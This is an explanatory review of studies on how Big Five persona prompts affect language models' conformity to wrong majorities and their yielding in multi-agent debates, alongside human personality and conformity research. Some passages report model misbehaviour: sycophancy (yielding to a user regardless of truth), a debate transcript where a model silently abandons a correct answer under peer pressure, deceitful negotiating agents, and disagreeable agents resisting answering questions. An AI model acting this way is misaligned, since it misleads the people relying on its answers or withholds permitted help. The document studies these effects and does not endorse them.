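# Big Five Personas and How Readily Language Models Yield to Social Pressure

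## Personality traits, social pressure and how a model is given a personality

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text, the prompt. The prompt can describe a character, and the model then answers more or less in that character's manner. A description that states or implies a level of some personality trait, with words such as "kind", "quarrelsome", "curious" or "conventional", is a trait persona. Psychologists have asked since the 1950s whether personality predicts which people give way to a group. Researchers now ask whether a prompt that makes a model sound agreeable or closed-minded also changes how readily it yields, meaning how readily it moves its stated answer or position towards that of others under social pressure.

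Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether a one-sentence persona changes how often a model conforms. The model had to say which of three lines matched a reference line in length, after five scripted peers had all written the same wrong answer into a shared transcript. The prompt told the model that it was taking part in a replication of a famous conformity experiment. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence that described the model as "warm, cooperative" and as valuing group harmony highly. In others, the sentence described it as "skeptical, independent-minded" and comfortable disagreeing with others. With the warm sentence, gpt-oss-120B (an OpenAI model that anyone can download) gave the peers' wrong answer on 96.7% of trials. With the sceptical sentence, it stopped following them. With no persona, it followed them on 83.3% of trials, so the sceptical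 sentence accounts for most of the gap between the two personas.

The gap could mean several things, and more than one may be true at once. Some researchers take it as evidence that personas can control a model's social behaviour. But the sceptical sentence comes close to telling the model to disagree, so the result may only show that the model follows instructions. The prompt also named the experiment, which is described many times in training data, so the model may be repeating an outcome it has often seen. A persona may also mostly change how a model talks and describes itself, in which case the large effect on these line judgments may not extend to much else.

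### Agreeableness and openness

The Big Five are the five broad dimensions that most personality psychologists use to describe people. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) describes each by its two poles: openness runs from intellectual curiosity to conventionality, conscientiousness from organisation to carelessness, extraversion from sociability to reserve, agreeableness from cooperation to antagonism, and neuroticism from emotional volatility to stability. Psychologists derived these dimensions from everyday adjectives, assuming that the differences between people that matter most in daily life have words of their own. They collected ratings of people on these adjectives and looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together.

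Each trait divides into narrower facets. The IPIP-NEO, a free questionnaire of 300 statements, measures six per trait. The facets of agreeableness include trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, and those of openness include imagination, artistic interests, adventurousness and intellect.

A psychologist would expect agreeable people to yield more readily to social pressure, because a trusting person takes other people's answers as honest and probably sound, and a cooperative one dislikes confrontation. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, chose agreeableness for their study of debates between models because it bears on whether an agent accommodates or resists the views of others. The expectation is weaker for altruism and sympathy, which are also parts of agreeableness, because caring about people doesn't require misreporting the length of a line unless contradicting them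 would hurt their feelings.

Openness could make people either more or less likely to conform. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, predicted that open people conform less, following Eck and Gebauer's argument that such people think for themselves and so have little need to copy the majority as a shortcut. But open people are also interested in new ideas, which often come from others, so they may change their minds more often, at least when the others give reasons.

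### Asch's line experiment

Bose adapted an experiment that Solomon Asch designed in the early 1950s around a task that people hardly ever get wrong on their own. A participant joins six to eight others who seem to be fellow participants but are confederates working for the experimenter. The experimenter shows everyone a line and, next to it, three lines of different lengths, one of which matches. Each person in turn says aloud which one it is. The real participant answers last according to Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, and next to last according to Franzen and Mader. On some trials the confederates answer correctly. On the critical trials they all give the same wrong answer, so the participant hears at least five people contradict what he can see before he answers.

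Franzen and Mader report that Asch's 123 participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of the critical trials, though papers that cite Asch's 1951 report tend to give about 32%. Later replications have mostly found similar rates. The share of wrong answers is easily confused with the share of participants who gave way at least once, which Capuano and Chekroun put at 75%. A quarter of participants therefore never gave way, and most of the rest resisted some of the time. These differences between participants make personality worth examining.

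The version of the experiment for models keeps the unanimous wrong majority but drops nearly everything else. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, the prompt lists seven previous participants, each with the answer C, and the model must reply with a single letter. The model is not in a room with these participants and will not meet them afterwards.

### Why people yield, and to whom

Asch's participants could go wrong for two different reasons. A participant might think that seven other people are more likely to be right than he is and conclude that he has misjudged the line, which psychologists call informational influence. Or he might be sure of what he sees but give the wrong answer because standing out is unpleasant, which is normative influence. Letting people answer privately can help separate the two, since the wish not to stand out should then matter much less. Capuano and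 Chekroun list several studies that did something like this. Pinel and colleagues (2010) found more conformity in public answers than in private ones. Aramovich and colleagues (2012), who had 170 students discuss torture in an online chat, found the same, but the majority still influenced the opinions that the students gave afterwards. Both motives seem to be real, and we can't tell from a single public answer which one produced it.

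Trust should increase informational yielding, while a liking for harmony should increase normative yielding. A model has no obvious counterpart to embarrassment, so researchers have had to improvise. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) treats pressure towards a word the model already prefers as informational and pressure towards a word it doesn't prefer as normative, and reports more conformity in the informational setting. This is a reasonable stand-in, but it measures how plausible the peers' answer is and has no equivalent of being watched.

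Who applies the pressure also matters. Conformity is yielding to a group, usually a majority, even if the group asks for nothing. Obedience is following an order from someone in authority. Asch's experiments tested conformity rather than obedience, because nobody ordered the participant to agree. Persuasion works through reasons, so a person who yields to it may be correcting a mistake. In AI research, sycophancy means yielding to a single user's opinion, whether or not it is right. Bose notes that researchers trace it to preference optimisation, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer.

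Experiments on models routinely mix persuasion, conformity and obedience. In a debate, the peers usually give reasons along with their answers, so the model faces persuasion and pressure to conform at the same time. Any trait persona also involves some obedience, because the model is following the prompt writer's instructions.

### Four ways to write a trait into a prompt

The shortest method is a one-sentence description, as in Bose's experiment. Xu and colleagues tried an even barer version. They told the model to assume high or low agreeableness as the Big Five model defines it, and added "Let this personality naturally influence how you communicate and respond". Their main prompt is longer. It sets agreeableness to high or low and the other four traits to neutral, then adds an instruction for the debate itself. In the low condition, that instruction includes the words "resist updating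 your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided", so the prompt describes the behaviour that the experiment measures.

A more systematic method uses graded adjective pairs. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg compiled adjectives that mark the two ends of each Big Five dimension, such as unkind and kind. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) mapped his list of 70 onto the facets of the IPIP-NEO and extended it to 104 to fill gaps. They put qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" before the adjectives to create nine levels, from the extreme low pole at level 1, through a neutral midpoint, to the extreme high pole at level 9. Keluskar and colleagues adopted this method. Their level 2 prompt for agreeableness begins "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful" and later includes cold, harsh and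 unsympathetic.

This method is attractive because Serapio-García and colleagues have tested it, in work that also appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They combined 45 trait prompts (nine levels for each of five traits) with 50 short biographies and had the models answer all 300 IPIP-NEO items under every combination, giving 675,000 responses per model. In 11 of the 12 models tested, questionnaire scores closely followed the trait levels in the prompts, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, and the traits that the prompt left alone stayed fairly stable. However, these scores are self-ratings, so they show only that a model with an "extremely kind" prompt rates itself as kind. The traits also appeared in social media posts that the models wrote, which is closer to behaviour but still quite different from giving in to a wrong majority.

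Adjective lists can also be insulting. Very unkind, very selfish and very cold are the wrong words for a stubborn but decent colleague. Keluskar and colleagues therefore wrote a neutral paraphrase that keeps the intended behaviour and drops the insults: "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy." Bose uses a very similar sentence as the low-agreeableness condition itself. Two papers can therefore both report on "low agreeableness" while one tests a hostile character and the other a merely independent one. The lists also differ in what they include in the trait. *LMLPA* (2024), which has a five-step scale instead of nine levels, puts "inflexible" among the markers of low agreeableness, which again comes close to naming the outcome.

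The third method is to paste statements from a personality questionnaire into the prompt as facts about the character, instead of asking the model to rate them. Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Personality*, did this with items from a published scale and built all 32 combinations of high and low on the five traits. Their agreeable agent has lines like "Inquire about others' well-being" and "Respect authority", and their disagreeable one has "Insult people". The statements are more concrete than adjectives, but they can also introduce qualities other than the intended trait. "Respect authority" is about obedience. The items for high openness include "Am quick to understand things", which describes the agent as clever and might make it keep its answer for reasons that have little to do with curiosity.

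Finally, the prompt can describe a character in a short biography from which the model has to infer the trait. An invented example is "You are Ruth, who runs the front desk of a village surgery. You can't bear a quarrel, and you let your sister choose every holiday." Neither sentence contains a trait word, yet most readers would call Ruth agreeable. Serapio-García and colleagues also used biographies ("My mother works at a bank. I work in an animal shelter"), but only to vary the background against which the models answered, and they set the traits with adjectives. In principle, a written character is the fairest test of whether a trait as such affects yielding, because it needn't mention agreement or disagreement. It is also the hardest to standardise, because two biographies differ in many ways besides the trait.

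### What counts as yielding in a model

The most direct sign of yielding is that a model gives one answer alone and another after hearing from peers or a user. Studies in Asch's style often score only whether the model answers wrongly on a critical trial, which works as long as it would have answered correctly alone. But on an invented symbol-matching task that Bose used in place of Asch's line task, Meta's Llama models got up to 10% of items wrong with no peers present.

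A lost debate is less direct evidence that a model has yielded. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model take turns answering a question for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers decides the final answer. Strong-agent influence is the percentage of questions on which the final answer matches the one the strong model gives alone. It counts only the questions where that answer differs from the weak side's and the final answer is one of the two, around 45% of the total. If 90 questions out of 200 qualify and the final answer matches the strong model's on 54 of them, its influence is 60%.

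One transcript shows how a model can give up a correct answer under social pressure. The question was which criterion engineers use to select the dimensions of a machine key from the standards. Answering alone, the strong model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. After two weaker models chose the thickness of the key, it switched to thickness without mentioning its earlier answer. With a low-agreeableness prompt, it kept its answer and criticised the others' reasoning, and both switched to its answer in the next round.

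However, the strong model can also lose a debate while keeping its answer through all four rounds. The weak side has two votes to its one, so it can win only if at least one opponent changes its answer. Strong-agent influence therefore depends on both a model's own resistance and its success in persuading the others, and a drop in it doesn't prove that the strong model gave way.

In bargaining, the sign of yielding is an accepted offer. Keluskar and colleagues had a buyer and a seller exchange prices until one of them accepted or the talks ended. Price cuts can be counted separately, since an agent can lower its price repeatedly without closing the deal. The weakest sign is voiced agreement, because it doesn't commit the agent to anything. Keluskar and colleagues also sorted what agents said to each other into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgments, where an acknowledgment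 explicitly accepts a teammate's contribution.

### Two measures of effect size

Studies of people usually report how strongly a trait is related to yielding as a correlation, *r*, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on agreeableness and give 3, 5, 2, 4 and 6 wrong answers in an Asch experiment. The averages are 3 and 4. To calculate *r*, we subtract the matching average from each person's score and number of errors, multiply the two differences, and add up the products for all five people, which gives 2 - 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 5. We then square the differences, add them up separately for scores and errors, and divide 5 by the square root of the product of those two sums. Both sums are 10, so the divisor is 10 and *r* = 0.5.

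As a rule of thumb for bell-shaped data, an *r* of 0.5 means that about two thirds of the people who are above average on the trait are also above average on yielding. With an *r* of 0.1, the share is about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Experiments that compare two conditions often use the standardised difference, *d*, instead. This is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread within a group. If an agreeable persona gives 6 wrong answers on average, a disagreeable one gives 4, and the standard deviation across runs within each condition is 4, then *d* = (6 - 4)/4 = 0.5. If the groups are the same size, this corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24.

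When the subjects are models, a small standard deviation can make *d* large even if the personas differ little. A hundred runs of one model with the same prompt may give nearly the same results, whereas a hundred people differ a good deal. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.5 instead of 4, *d* would be 4, although the two personas would still differ by only two answers.

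## What human studies find about personality and conformity

Psychologists began looking for personality traits linked to conformity soon after Asch published his results. Franzen and Mader call Crutchfield's *Conformity and character* (1955) the first such study, but *Some personality correlates of independence of judgment* (1953) had already looked for these traits among participants in Asch's experiment.

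Crutchfield drew on a group of 100 men who spent three days in 1953 at the Institute of Personality Assessment and Research, where psychologists assessed qualities associated with professional success. Franzen and Mader's review of his results gives the sample for the trait findings as 50. Unlike Asch's participants, the men answered anonymously, but group pressure still influenced their answers. Of 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of the 50 who saw a group agree.

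The men who conformed least were intellectually competent, self-assertive, adventurous, tolerant of ambiguity and relaxed about rules. Those who conformed most were authoritarian, anxious, distrustful and conventional. In Big Five terms, the conformers were mainly low in openness. Their distrust doesn't fit the expectation that agreeable, trusting people yield. Conformity showed no substantial correlation with neuroticism, even though anxiety is part of neuroticism.

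Fifty men are too few to support such a detailed profile. With so many characteristics measured, a few will correlate with conformity by chance, and some of the measures were crude, such as the staff's own impressions of intellectual competence. Even the difference between men and women was inconsistent. In a second study, Crutchfield found that female students conformed more than male students, but in a third, 50 female graduates conformed less than the men in the first.

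Early researchers also considered whether a need for approval makes people conform. Strickland and Crowne had 64 female students judge sounds under group pressure, and those who scored high on a social desirability scale conformed more. Such scales ask people whether they have virtues that hardly anyone has, on the theory that those who say yes want to look good. Psychologists later took this result as a reason to measure conformity with a questionnaire.

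### Stability and plasticity

People who rate themselves as agreeable also tend to rate themselves as conscientious and emotionally stable (the opposite of neurotic), and extraverts tend to rate themselves as open. Digman (1997) found this pattern in 14 studies. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins replicated it in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity* (2002). They called what agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability have in common "stability", and what extraversion and openness have in common "plasticity". They expected stable people to conform more, since anxious, quarrelsome or unreliable people may be less willing or able to do what society expects. They expected plastic people to conform less, because these people like to explore and conformity limits them to what others approve of.

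They tested this on 245 students and 222 people recruited around Toronto. Everyone rated themselves on Goldberg's adjectives, and the students also filled in the NEO PI-R, a long questionnaire that measures six facets of each trait. In their statistical model, scoring one standard deviation higher in stability was associated with conformity 0.98 standard deviations higher among the students and 0.69 higher in the community sample. Scoring one standard deviation higher in plasticity was associated with conformity 0.48 standard deviations lower among the students and 0.42 lower in the community sample. Together, stability and plasticity explained 76% of the variation in conformity among the students and 34% in the community sample.

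The study measured conformity with two questionnaires, the Impression Management scale and Eysenck's Lie scale, and no participant faced a group. Both scales ask about common misdeeds such as lying, gossiping, cheating and littering, and psychologists designed them to catch people who make themselves look too good. A high scorer who claims that he doesn't gossip or litter may be telling the truth or flattering himself. Either way, he hasn't given up a correct answer because other people gave a wrong one.

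DeYoung and colleagues knew this and defended the scales. They pointed out that correcting people's self-ratings for these scores tends to make the ratings agree less with observers' ratings, which suggests that the scales capture real differences in conduct. They also cited Strickland and Crowne as evidence that high scorers are more susceptible to social expectations. That second argument is now weaker. Franzen and Mader's Asch experiment included a measure of the need for approval and a short version of the scale Strickland and Crowne had used. Neither predicted conformity in the whole sample, though the need for approval had a small effect among women.

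Self-flattery could also produce much of the correlation on its own. People who shade every answer in their own favour will score as kind, reliable and calm, and will also deny gossiping. Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) criticises the study on these grounds, arguing that response tendencies may be one reason why Big Five scales correlate. If so, stability is partly a tendency to describe oneself favourably. A newer result is consistent with this criticism. *Using conformity and social ability to predict the general factor of personality* (Dunkel, van der Linden and Kawamoto, 2024) analysed data on 206 people from the Oregon Youth Study. The general factor is broader than stability and sums up what personality traits have in common. Conformity explained some of it, but response bias and social effectiveness explained more.

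The negative result for plasticity appears only after adjusting for stability. Stable people in these samples also tended to be plastic, with a correlation of 0.45 among the students and 0.53 in the community sample, and the figure of -0.48 compares people who are equally stable. To recover the plain correlation between plasticity and conformity, we add back the part due to stability. This gives -0.48 + 0.45 × 0.98 = -0.04 for the students and -0.42 + 0.53 × 0.69 = -0.05 for the community sample. So knowing only how outgoing and curious a person was would barely have helped predict their conformity score. The raw correlations for openness, between -0.13 and 0.04, are also small, whereas those for agreeableness run from 0.22 to 0.42.

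A prompt that sets a language model's openness high and its other traits at neutral resembles a human study that adjusts for those traits. Without that adjustment, a study of open people doesn't hold the other traits fixed.

### Cartoons in front of a group

Kosloff, Irish and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea on behaviour in *Assessing relationships between conformity and meta-traits in an Asch-like paradigm*. They asked students to rate how funny some unfunny cartoons were. Of these students, 103 rated the cartoons alone and 102 did so surrounded by confederates who gave high ratings. According to Franzen and Mader, the 102 were all women and gave their ratings publicly. Kosloff and colleagues measured personality with the NEO Five Factor Inventory-3, an established questionnaire.

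The confederates raised the ratings a great deal, especially among participants high in stability. Low neuroticism, high agreeableness and high conscientiousness were each associated with conformity, while extraversion and openness were not. Agreeable people might rate a bad cartoon generously without any pressure, so the comparison with students who rated alone makes it harder to mistake a generous rater for a conformer.

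This supports the stability part of DeYoung and colleagues' theory but not the plasticity part. Capuano and Chekroun report that plasticity was related to conformity only in ratings given privately, where participants higher in plasticity conformed more.

### Lines and political opinions in Bern

Franzen and Mader used Asch's original task. In the spring of 2021 they recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern, 61% of them women, with an average age of about 23. Each participant sat in the fifth of six seats, with confederates in the other five, and so heard four answers before giving their own. On six of the ten line tasks, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. All participants received 20 Swiss francs, and about half could earn another franc for each correct answer.

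The final sample was 202 people after eight were dropped, three of whom had recognised the experiment or suspected the confederates. Participants without the extra payment gave wrong answers on 33% of the critical trials, or 1.97 out of six on average. With the payment, the rate fell to 25%, or 1.47 out of six. Among those without it, 10% went along with the group on the first critical trial and 47% did on the trial where the group was most successful. When the confederates answered correctly, hardly anyone made a mistake.

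The participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about politics, again after hearing the others. Franzen and Mader randomly varied whether the confederates said yes or no. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, and when it said they shouldn't, 29% did. The figures for giving the Swiss government more power were 27% and 3%. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Group pressure affected political opinions about as much as judgments about lines, although the questions were fairly mild and many of the students may never have thought about them.

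Afterwards each participant filled in a questionnaire alone. It measured each Big Five trait with two items and also covered self-esteem, intelligence and the need for approval. Franzen and Mader used all these measures together to predict how many wrong answers a person gave on the six critical line trials. They didn't run the same analysis on the political answers. Openness was the only Big Five trait with a statistically significant effect, and more open people conformed less. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval had no significant effect in the full sample.

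The openness effect may be small, since in a sample of 202 a correlation of about 0.14 is enough to be significant at the 5% level. It could also be a fluke. If none of the eight characteristics Franzen and Mader measured had a real effect, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. However, they predicted the openness effect before looking at the data, and it was their only prediction about the Big Five. They call the result puzzling and say it must be replicated before it can count as reliable. They reported it again in a 2025 talk, but from the same data.

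The prediction rests on Eck and Gebauer's argument that open people rely little on the "conformity heuristic", the shortcut of copying the majority, because it mainly saves effort and they enjoy working things out. The argument fits best when finding the right answer takes some thought. The need for a shortcut is less obvious when comparing lines, though the lines differed only slightly on six of the ten tasks.

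An earlier theory gives open people a slightly different motive. In *Cross-cultural variations in Big Five relationships with religiosity*, Gebauer, Bleidorn and colleagues propose that agreeable and conscientious people move towards the norms of their culture, while open people move away from them. A contrarian, who moves away from norms, would disagree with the group even when it was right, whereas an independent thinker would agree with it on those trials. Participants in Bern made almost no errors when the confederates answered correctly, which suggests that few of them were contrarians. If the openness effect is real, independent thinking explains it better.

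### Why the two experiments disagree

The two main experiments found effects of different traits. Kosloff and colleagues found effects of agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism but not of openness, while Franzen and Mader found an effect of openness but not of the other three. Gebauer and colleagues predict that agreeable and conscientious people will conform and that open people won't. Kosloff and colleagues' results support the prediction about agreeableness and conscientiousness, and Franzen and Mader's support the one about openness.

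Some of this may be chance. Suppose that agreeableness and openness each had a true correlation of 0.15 with conformity, one positive and one negative. A study of 202 people would detect such a correlation a little more than half the time, and a study of 102 people about a third of the time. Two studies of these sizes would often pick out different traits, even if personality were related to conformity in the same way in both.

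The tasks also differ in ways that should matter. A cartoon has no correct rating, so a woman who calls it funny because everyone else is enjoying it gives up very little by being polite. Agreeable people might do that and still refuse to misreport the length of a line. Other tasks have linked conformity to other combinations of traits. In *Personality and Memory Conformity*, participants answered questions about a film after receiving further information about it, some of it false. Those who were less open, less extraverted and less neurotic repeated more of the false information. The openness result matches the one from Bern, and the neuroticism result matches the one from the cartoon study. Agreeable participants repeated more of the accurate information.

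Personality may also affect why people conform more than it affects how often they do. Hellmer and colleagues (2018), in *Preschoolers conformity and its motivation is linked to own and parents personalities*, gave an Asch-like task to 59 children aged three and a half, then checked what those who went along with the group privately believed. Children high in openness and low in extraversion tended towards informational conformity, meaning they had come to believe the group's wrong answer. This is a small study of very young children, but it suggests that open people might defy a group that is obviously wrong and still learn readily from one that could be right.

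Franzen and Mader acknowledge that the ten-item questionnaire is a weak point of the Bern study. It has only two items per trait, too few to cover a trait's six facets. In DeYoung and colleagues' student sample, correlations between facets of agreeableness and the Impression Management scale ranged from 0.11 for tender-mindedness to 0.54 for straightforwardness. That scale is a poor measure of conformity, but the range shows how much a result can depend on which facets the two items cover. Noisy measures also tend to hide real correlations, so the absence of an agreeableness effect in Bern is weaker evidence than it looks. Noise can't easily explain why openness, also measured with two items, did show an effect.

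Both experiments used students, who differ less from each other in age and experience than the general population does. In *The Limits of Conformity*, Franzen and Wöhner repeated the Bern experiment with 201 members of the public and found conformity almost as strong, which makes it less likely that the overall level is peculiar to students. These findings leave open whether personality matters more outside universities. Participants yielded less as the political statements became more extreme, and more when the confederates were well dressed and had prestigious jobs. Capuano and Chekroun reviewed 48 articles published since 2004 and concluded that context plays the central role.

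Each participant also took part in only one session. Someone who gives in four times out of six may conform habitually, or may have been tired or liked the student in the next seat. People answer a personality questionnaire by reporting how they usually behave, so their answers should predict their average behaviour over many occasions better than their behaviour in one session.

Psychologists often explain weak effects of personality by the strength of the situation. In a strong situation, nearly everyone understands what is expected and does it, so personality makes little difference. Almost all drivers stop at a red light, whether they are agreeable or not. Asch's experiment looks like a strong situation, and the group does have a large effect. Capuano and Chekroun cite a meta-analysis of 125 Asch-type studies with an average effect size of 0.89.

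However, the average participant in Bern went along with only two wrong answers out of six, and Asch's participants also differed widely in how often they gave in, which leaves a great deal of variation that personality could explain. The strong-situation argument fits the critical trials much less well than the trials on which the group was right, where almost nobody erred. The results of Kosloff and colleagues do not clearly favour it either. Plasticity mattered only in private, as the argument would predict, but stability mattered face to face, where the pressure was greatest. A more likely explanation is that people are torn between the group's answer and what they see, and broad traits such as agreeableness do little to predict which they will follow.

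### Obedience

Agreeableness has also predicted obedience in at least one well-known setting. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Bègue and colleagues (2015) studied a version staged as a game show. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) reports that agreeable and conscientious participants in that study administered harsher punishments.

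Participants had to choose between cooperating with the person giving the orders and sparing the victim. Agreeable people seem to have hurt the stranger more in this study because the cooperative side of agreeableness outweighed the sympathetic side. Conscientious people follow rules and finish what they start, which in this setting means continuing to punish. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are also two of the three traits associated with conformity to the cartoon ratings.

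The third trait, neuroticism, showed the opposite pattern. Zeigler-Hill and colleagues had an experimenter order participants to blast another person with loud noise, and the more neurotic ones needed few prompts before they complied. Gudjonsson and colleagues found that neurotic people describe themselves as more compliant, while extraverts describe themselves as less compliant. Haring and colleagues suggest that neurotic people are eager to avoid conflict. That would explain why they obey, but we would then also expect them to agree with a group, and in the cartoon experiment the least neurotic women agreed most. So the people who yield to an order are not necessarily the ones who yield to a majority.

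The link between agreeableness and obedience is also partly a matter of definition. Costa and colleagues counted compliance as a facet of agreeableness, and the NEO PI-R still measures it as one. People who say they usually give in therefore score higher on agreeableness, so the score partly predicts obedience from people's own reports of how compliant they are. A better test would leave out compliance and check whether the other facets, such as trust and altruism, still predict who obeys.

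## The view that agreeableness prompts control who gives way in a debate

Personality poorly predicts which people will give in to a group. Researchers who build systems of several agents, each a copy of a language model with its own prompt and its own turn to speak, have higher hopes for it. This is partly because they only need a character description that reliably changes which agent gives way, and don't need to show that a model has a personality. Xu and colleagues state this view most clearly. They call agreeableness a "controllable behavioral lever" for changing which side wins a disagreement, and they regard their prompts as a way to configure behaviour, whether or not models have stable traits like those of people.

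Other researchers had already built similar agents. In *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) set up small societies of "easy-going" agents, which adapt to different situations and get along with everyone, and "overconfident" agents, which overestimate their own competence and resist other agents' opinions. The contrast is close to that between high and low agreeableness, though neither is a Big Five trait. Another team tried "stubborn" and "suggestible" agents. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) report in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* that the stubborn agents in that work tended to lead the group to its conclusion. Two suggestible agents could keep influencing each other without settling, and groups with too many stubborn agents were more likely to deadlock.

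In *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, Huang and Hadfi (2024) used the Big Five instead of these invented types. They had agents with synthetic Big Five profiles bargain with each other, and describe both compromising and deceitful behaviour in the dialogues. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) uses the same kind of adjective prompt to simulate disputes between buyers and sellers. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of price negotiation, also sets its agents' personalities, because experimenters control for personality in human participants.

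### Speaking first and speaking last

The order in which models speak affects who wins a debate between them, and Xu and colleagues wanted to fix this. Each of their teams had one strong agent, either Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and two weak agents, both copies of one of five less capable models. This made ten pairings. The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AQuA-RAT has algebra word problems. Answering alone, the strong models got 62.32% right on average and the weak ones 41.29%.

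Without any personality prompts, strong-agent influence was 79.84% when the strong agent spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. At those rates, if the agents disagreed on 90 of 200 questions, the strong agent would win about 72 of the disputes if it spoke first and about 53 if last.

A strong agent that speaks last sees two answers from its peers before giving its own. Xu and colleagues know what it would have answered alone only because they asked it the same question separately. Its position is therefore quite like that of Asch's participant, with two confederates instead of six or more. The debate prompt also encourages it to agree by telling agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give "an updated answer". Agents must also write their answer before their justification, so a model without hidden reasoning has to choose before it has worked through the question.

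Speaking last hurt the strong agent most when it was only slightly better than its opponents. On SuperGPQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 80% of disputes when it spoke before two copies of the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 22% when it spoke after them.

### Changing one side's agreeableness

Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent in last place and added a personality prompt either to it or to both weak agents. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from the same debates without personality prompts.

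| Agents with a personality prompt | Strong-agent influence | Accuracy of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, low agreeableness | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent, high agreeableness | -11.07 | -5.13 |
| Weak agents, low agreeableness | -4.84 | -2.42 |
| Weak agents, high agreeableness | +3.76 | -0.02 |
| Strong agent, low extraversion | -4.14 | -2.53 |
| Strong agent, high extraversion | -3.04 | -2.21 |
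| Weak agents, low extraversion | +3.94 | +0.78 |
| Weak agents, high extraversion | +3.92 | +0.09 |

On average, the less agreeable side gained influence in all four agreeableness conditions. Out of the 90 disputes in the example, the strong agent would win about 62 with the low-agreeableness prompt and 43 with the high one, compared with 53 without a prompt. The low prompt recovered a little under half of what the strong agent had lost by speaking last. Because the strong agent had only one vote, it had to persuade at least one weak agent to win each extra dispute. So prompting one agent changed how often the others gave way, although their own prompts stayed the same.

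Prompting the strong agent had consistent effects across the 40 results behind each average, one for each pairing on each benchmark. Low agreeableness raised the strong agent's influence in 36 of them, and high agreeableness lowered it in 38. These results share questions and models, so they are weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

The effects were much smaller on algebra than on the other benchmarks. Low agreeableness raised influence by about 4 points on algebra and by 9 to 14 points on the others. High agreeableness lowered it by about 3 points on algebra and by 12 to 16 on the others. This may be because an agent can check algebra for itself, whereas on a question of specialist knowledge it often has little to go on except who says what. The strong agent already won 73% of the algebra disputes, which left less room for improvement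 but doesn't explain why high agreeableness lowered its influence so little.

The results for the weak agents are less convincing. Low agreeableness should have helped them win more disputes, but it did so in only 24 of the 40 results. Most of the average effect comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In its two pairings, strong-agent influence fell by about 19 points, while in the other eight it fell by only about 1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the strong agent's influence rose by about 3 points, so the prompt made the weak side slightly easier to beat. The prompt instructed weak agents to hold out unless they saw strong counter-evidence, and Flash-Lite may have treated the strong agent's arguments as such evidence.

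Prompting for agreeableness therefore works reliably on the strong agents, but these were only two models from one company. Its effect on any other model has to be tested separately.

### Why more influence didn't always mean more correct answers

The strong agent is right more often than the weak ones, so the debate should usually produce more correct answers when the strong agent wins more disputes. But the weak side may be right, or both sides may be wrong. With the low-agreeableness prompt, the strong agent wins about nine more disputes over 200 questions, but the debate produces only about three more correct answers. This would happen if, for example, the strong agent were right in five of those nine disputes, the weak agents in two, and neither side in the other two.

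Xu and colleagues also paired a disagreeable strong agent with agreeable weak agents. Strong-agent influence rose to 71.43%, the highest average in any condition where the strong agent spoke last, but accuracy was 67.23%, compared with 68.08% when only the strong agent had a prompt. They conclude that the strong agent needs enough resistance to keep its answer when it speaks last, but not so much that the team loses what the weak agents know. They argue that the weak agents do contribute, because debates without personality prompts reached 66.43% accuracy, about four points more than the strong agents achieved alone.

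However, this average combines very different results for the two strong models. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 52.6% right alone, and its debates averaged about 61.6%. Gemini 3 Flash got 72.0% right alone, and its debates averaged about 71.2%, so debate did not improve on its solo accuracy. Low agreeableness raised the influence of both models by similar amounts, roughly 9 and 10 points, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points in debates with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 3 points in those with Gemini 3 Flash.

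This suggests that making an agent stubborn helps if it is much better than its opponents, as Gemini 3 Flash was, and does little if its advantage is small, which is a simpler rule than balance. It is unclear how much of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain from debating came from the weak agents, because a debate also gives a model four turns to reconsider an answer that it would otherwise give once, with a very brief explanation. To separate these effects, we would need to let the strong model reconsider its own answers for four rounds without peers.

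The low-agreeableness prompt doesn't seem to have made the agents worse at the task itself, although Duan and colleagues found that disagreeable agents built on the model GLM-4-Flash tended to resist answering questions and were less accurate. When the seven models answered alone, their average accuracy was 47.30% without a personality prompt and 46.91% with the low-agreeableness one, so the changes in the debates must come mainly from how the agents dealt with each other.

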